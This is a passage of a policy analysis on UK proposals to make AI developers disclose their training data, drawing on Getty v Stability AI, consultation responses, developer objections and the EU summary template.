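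Rights holders want far more detail than the EU requires. The News Media Association asked for file names, identifiers and the name of the publisher the developer took each item from. Respondents to the government's consultation wanted to know who operates each crawler, what its purpose is, when it makes each visit and which other companies use the data it collects.

Some respondents suggested two levels of disclosure. Developers would publish a general list of sources, and a rights holder who suspected a specific breach could ask for details of individual works. The respondents compared this second level to a subject access request, which lets people ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them. Being able to ask would be more useful to most creators than a public list of billions of files, because they want to know about their own work.

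#### A presumption of use

Disclosure works only if the developer has kept records. Getty wanted to argue that gaps in Stability's records should count against the company, but the judge refused to allow that part of its statement because Getty had not identified what was missing. This is a reasonable rule of procedure, but it is hard for rights holders to meet when they have never seen the records.

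A presumption of use would shift the burden of proof to the developer. Suppose a photographer shows that her picture was in a dataset the developer used, and the developer replies that its filters may have removed it, which she can't check. Under the presumption, the court would assume that the developer had trained on the picture unless the developer proved otherwise. That seems fair, since the developer ran the filters and could have kept a log. Parliament would probably have to limit the rule to future models, because companies can't produce records they never kept.

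The presumption would have added little to Getty's case. Stability had agreed not to dispute that it used 17 sample works, but Getty lacked proof of where the training took place. A presumption that training took place in the UK would be much harder to defend because it would usually be false, as the largest developers train abroad.

#### Cheaper claims

Britain's Intellectual Property Enterprise Court already has a small claims track for copyright disputes worth up to £10,000, in which people can represent themselves and risk very little in costs. An illustrator with a few dozen pictures in a dataset could well have a claim of that size.

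She would struggle to get through the evidence. Reading Stability's 78,000 pages at one page a minute would take 1,300 hours, or about 37 weeks of full-time work. No small claims procedure could handle disclosure on that scale, so a low-cost court also needs a disclosure rule.

Sharing the cost is difficult too. Getty's case originally included a claim on behalf of the more than 50,000 photographers and other contributors thought to have licensed work exclusively to Getty. The High Court stopped that part in January 2025. Stait and colleagues say this was mainly because the judge doubted that the group could be adequately defined, or that a joint claim would avoid examining each person's position separately.

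### Objections from developers

#### Trade secrets

Developers say detailed disclosure could reveal how they select and combine their data. UK Interactive Entertainment, the video games trade body, warned the UK government about trade secrets and confidentiality agreements.

This is a good argument for limiting what companies must publish, but a weaker one for letting them disclose nothing. The EU lets companies withhold trade secrets, and naming a public dataset such as LAION-5B reveals little that a competitor could use. Courts also routinely handle confidential material. Getty agreed to confidentiality terms, and its lawyers eventually saw the unredacted documents. A two-level system could disclose the detailed answers on similar terms.

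#### Cost to small firms

The Startup Coalition told the government that software could not reliably identify every work in a dataset, so people would have to check the results. It said start-ups "do not have this luxury". One web page may contain several works with different owners, and there is often no reliable information about who those owners are. Developers also discard some of what they collect.

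Rights holders reply that companies must already know what they trained on. One respondent said disclosure "would merely be keeping a record of what they are doing already". Mr Wagrez's evidence suggests this is too optimistic, at least for a young company moving quickly.

How much work disclosure takes depends mainly on whether developers have to list web addresses or identify works. The LAION subsets behind Stable Diffusion contain about three billion addresses. At 100 bytes each, these would take up around 300 gigabytes, far less than the pictures themselves, and the training software could save them automatically. Finding out who owns each picture would be an enormous job. A list of addresses would let a photographer search for her own website, although she could easily miss copies of her work on other sites.

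Hugging Face, which hosts many public datasets, supports the rights holders on this point. It told the government that proper documentation need not be an undue burden if developers have the right tools, and that the best-documented datasets on its site are also the most downloaded. Documentation may be a sign of a good dataset more than the cause of its popularity.

Parliament could also exempt small firms. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords committee, has asked for statutory transparency requirements for "large AI developers" (Wired-Gov, *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report*). Limiting the requirements to large developers would exempt start-ups that fine-tune other companies' models, since these start-ups often could not describe the original training data.

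#### Summaries too vague to use

In early 2025, before the template for training-data summaries existed, many creative organisations expected the EU's approach to be ineffective, although some called it a step in the right direction. Their concern is still valid, because rights holders can seldom use a summary that doesn't list individual works to prove that a developer copied a particular one.

Rights holders can still use a summary to work out whom to question and to spot contradictions, for example if a developer says it respects opt-outs but lists a dataset compiled without checking for them. For proof, they would need the second level of disclosure, which the EU template does not provide.

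### Where the two sides come closest

More than 90% of those who answered the government's question on disclosure thought developers should reveal their sources. Most respondents came from the creative side, but technology companies also generally supported more transparency. The working group agreed that transparency should be "meaningful and actionable", but could not agree on how much detail that requires.

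Crawler disclosure may be the easiest place to start, because most major AI companies already publish information about their crawlers. Cloudflare wants the law to require operators to state each crawler's purpose and give contact details. Such a law would make running a disguised crawler an offence, or at least a breach of a clear rule, though it would not expose those crawlers.

A public summary like the EU's also looks achievable. Several AI providers told the government that close alignment with the EU could simplify their obligations, and large developers that sell there already have to prepare one. Rights holders would accept it only as a minimum. Negotiations would be harder over answering individual requests and over whether any of this should be compulsory.

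The government has not committed to a position on either question. Pinsent Masons' *‘Workable’ AI copyright solutions lacking amidst UK policy ‘reset’* reports that two cabinet ministers, Liz Kendall and Lisa Nandy, conceded to the Lords committee that they had yet to find workable solutions on transparency. The government plans to develop best practice with help from companies that train abroad, and this would inform "any future potential legislation". In March, Kendall also promised Parliament a review meant to show whether the government has a role in filling the gaps. techUK's *A reset not a retreat on AI copyright* calls the government's chosen areas of work important but questions whether ministers will find it any easier to reach agreement on them.

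The government acknowledges that a developer may be reluctant to follow best practice and disclose its data if its competitors do not. The first company to publish a detailed list would be the easiest to sue. A legal duty would remove that disadvantage by applying to its competitors too.
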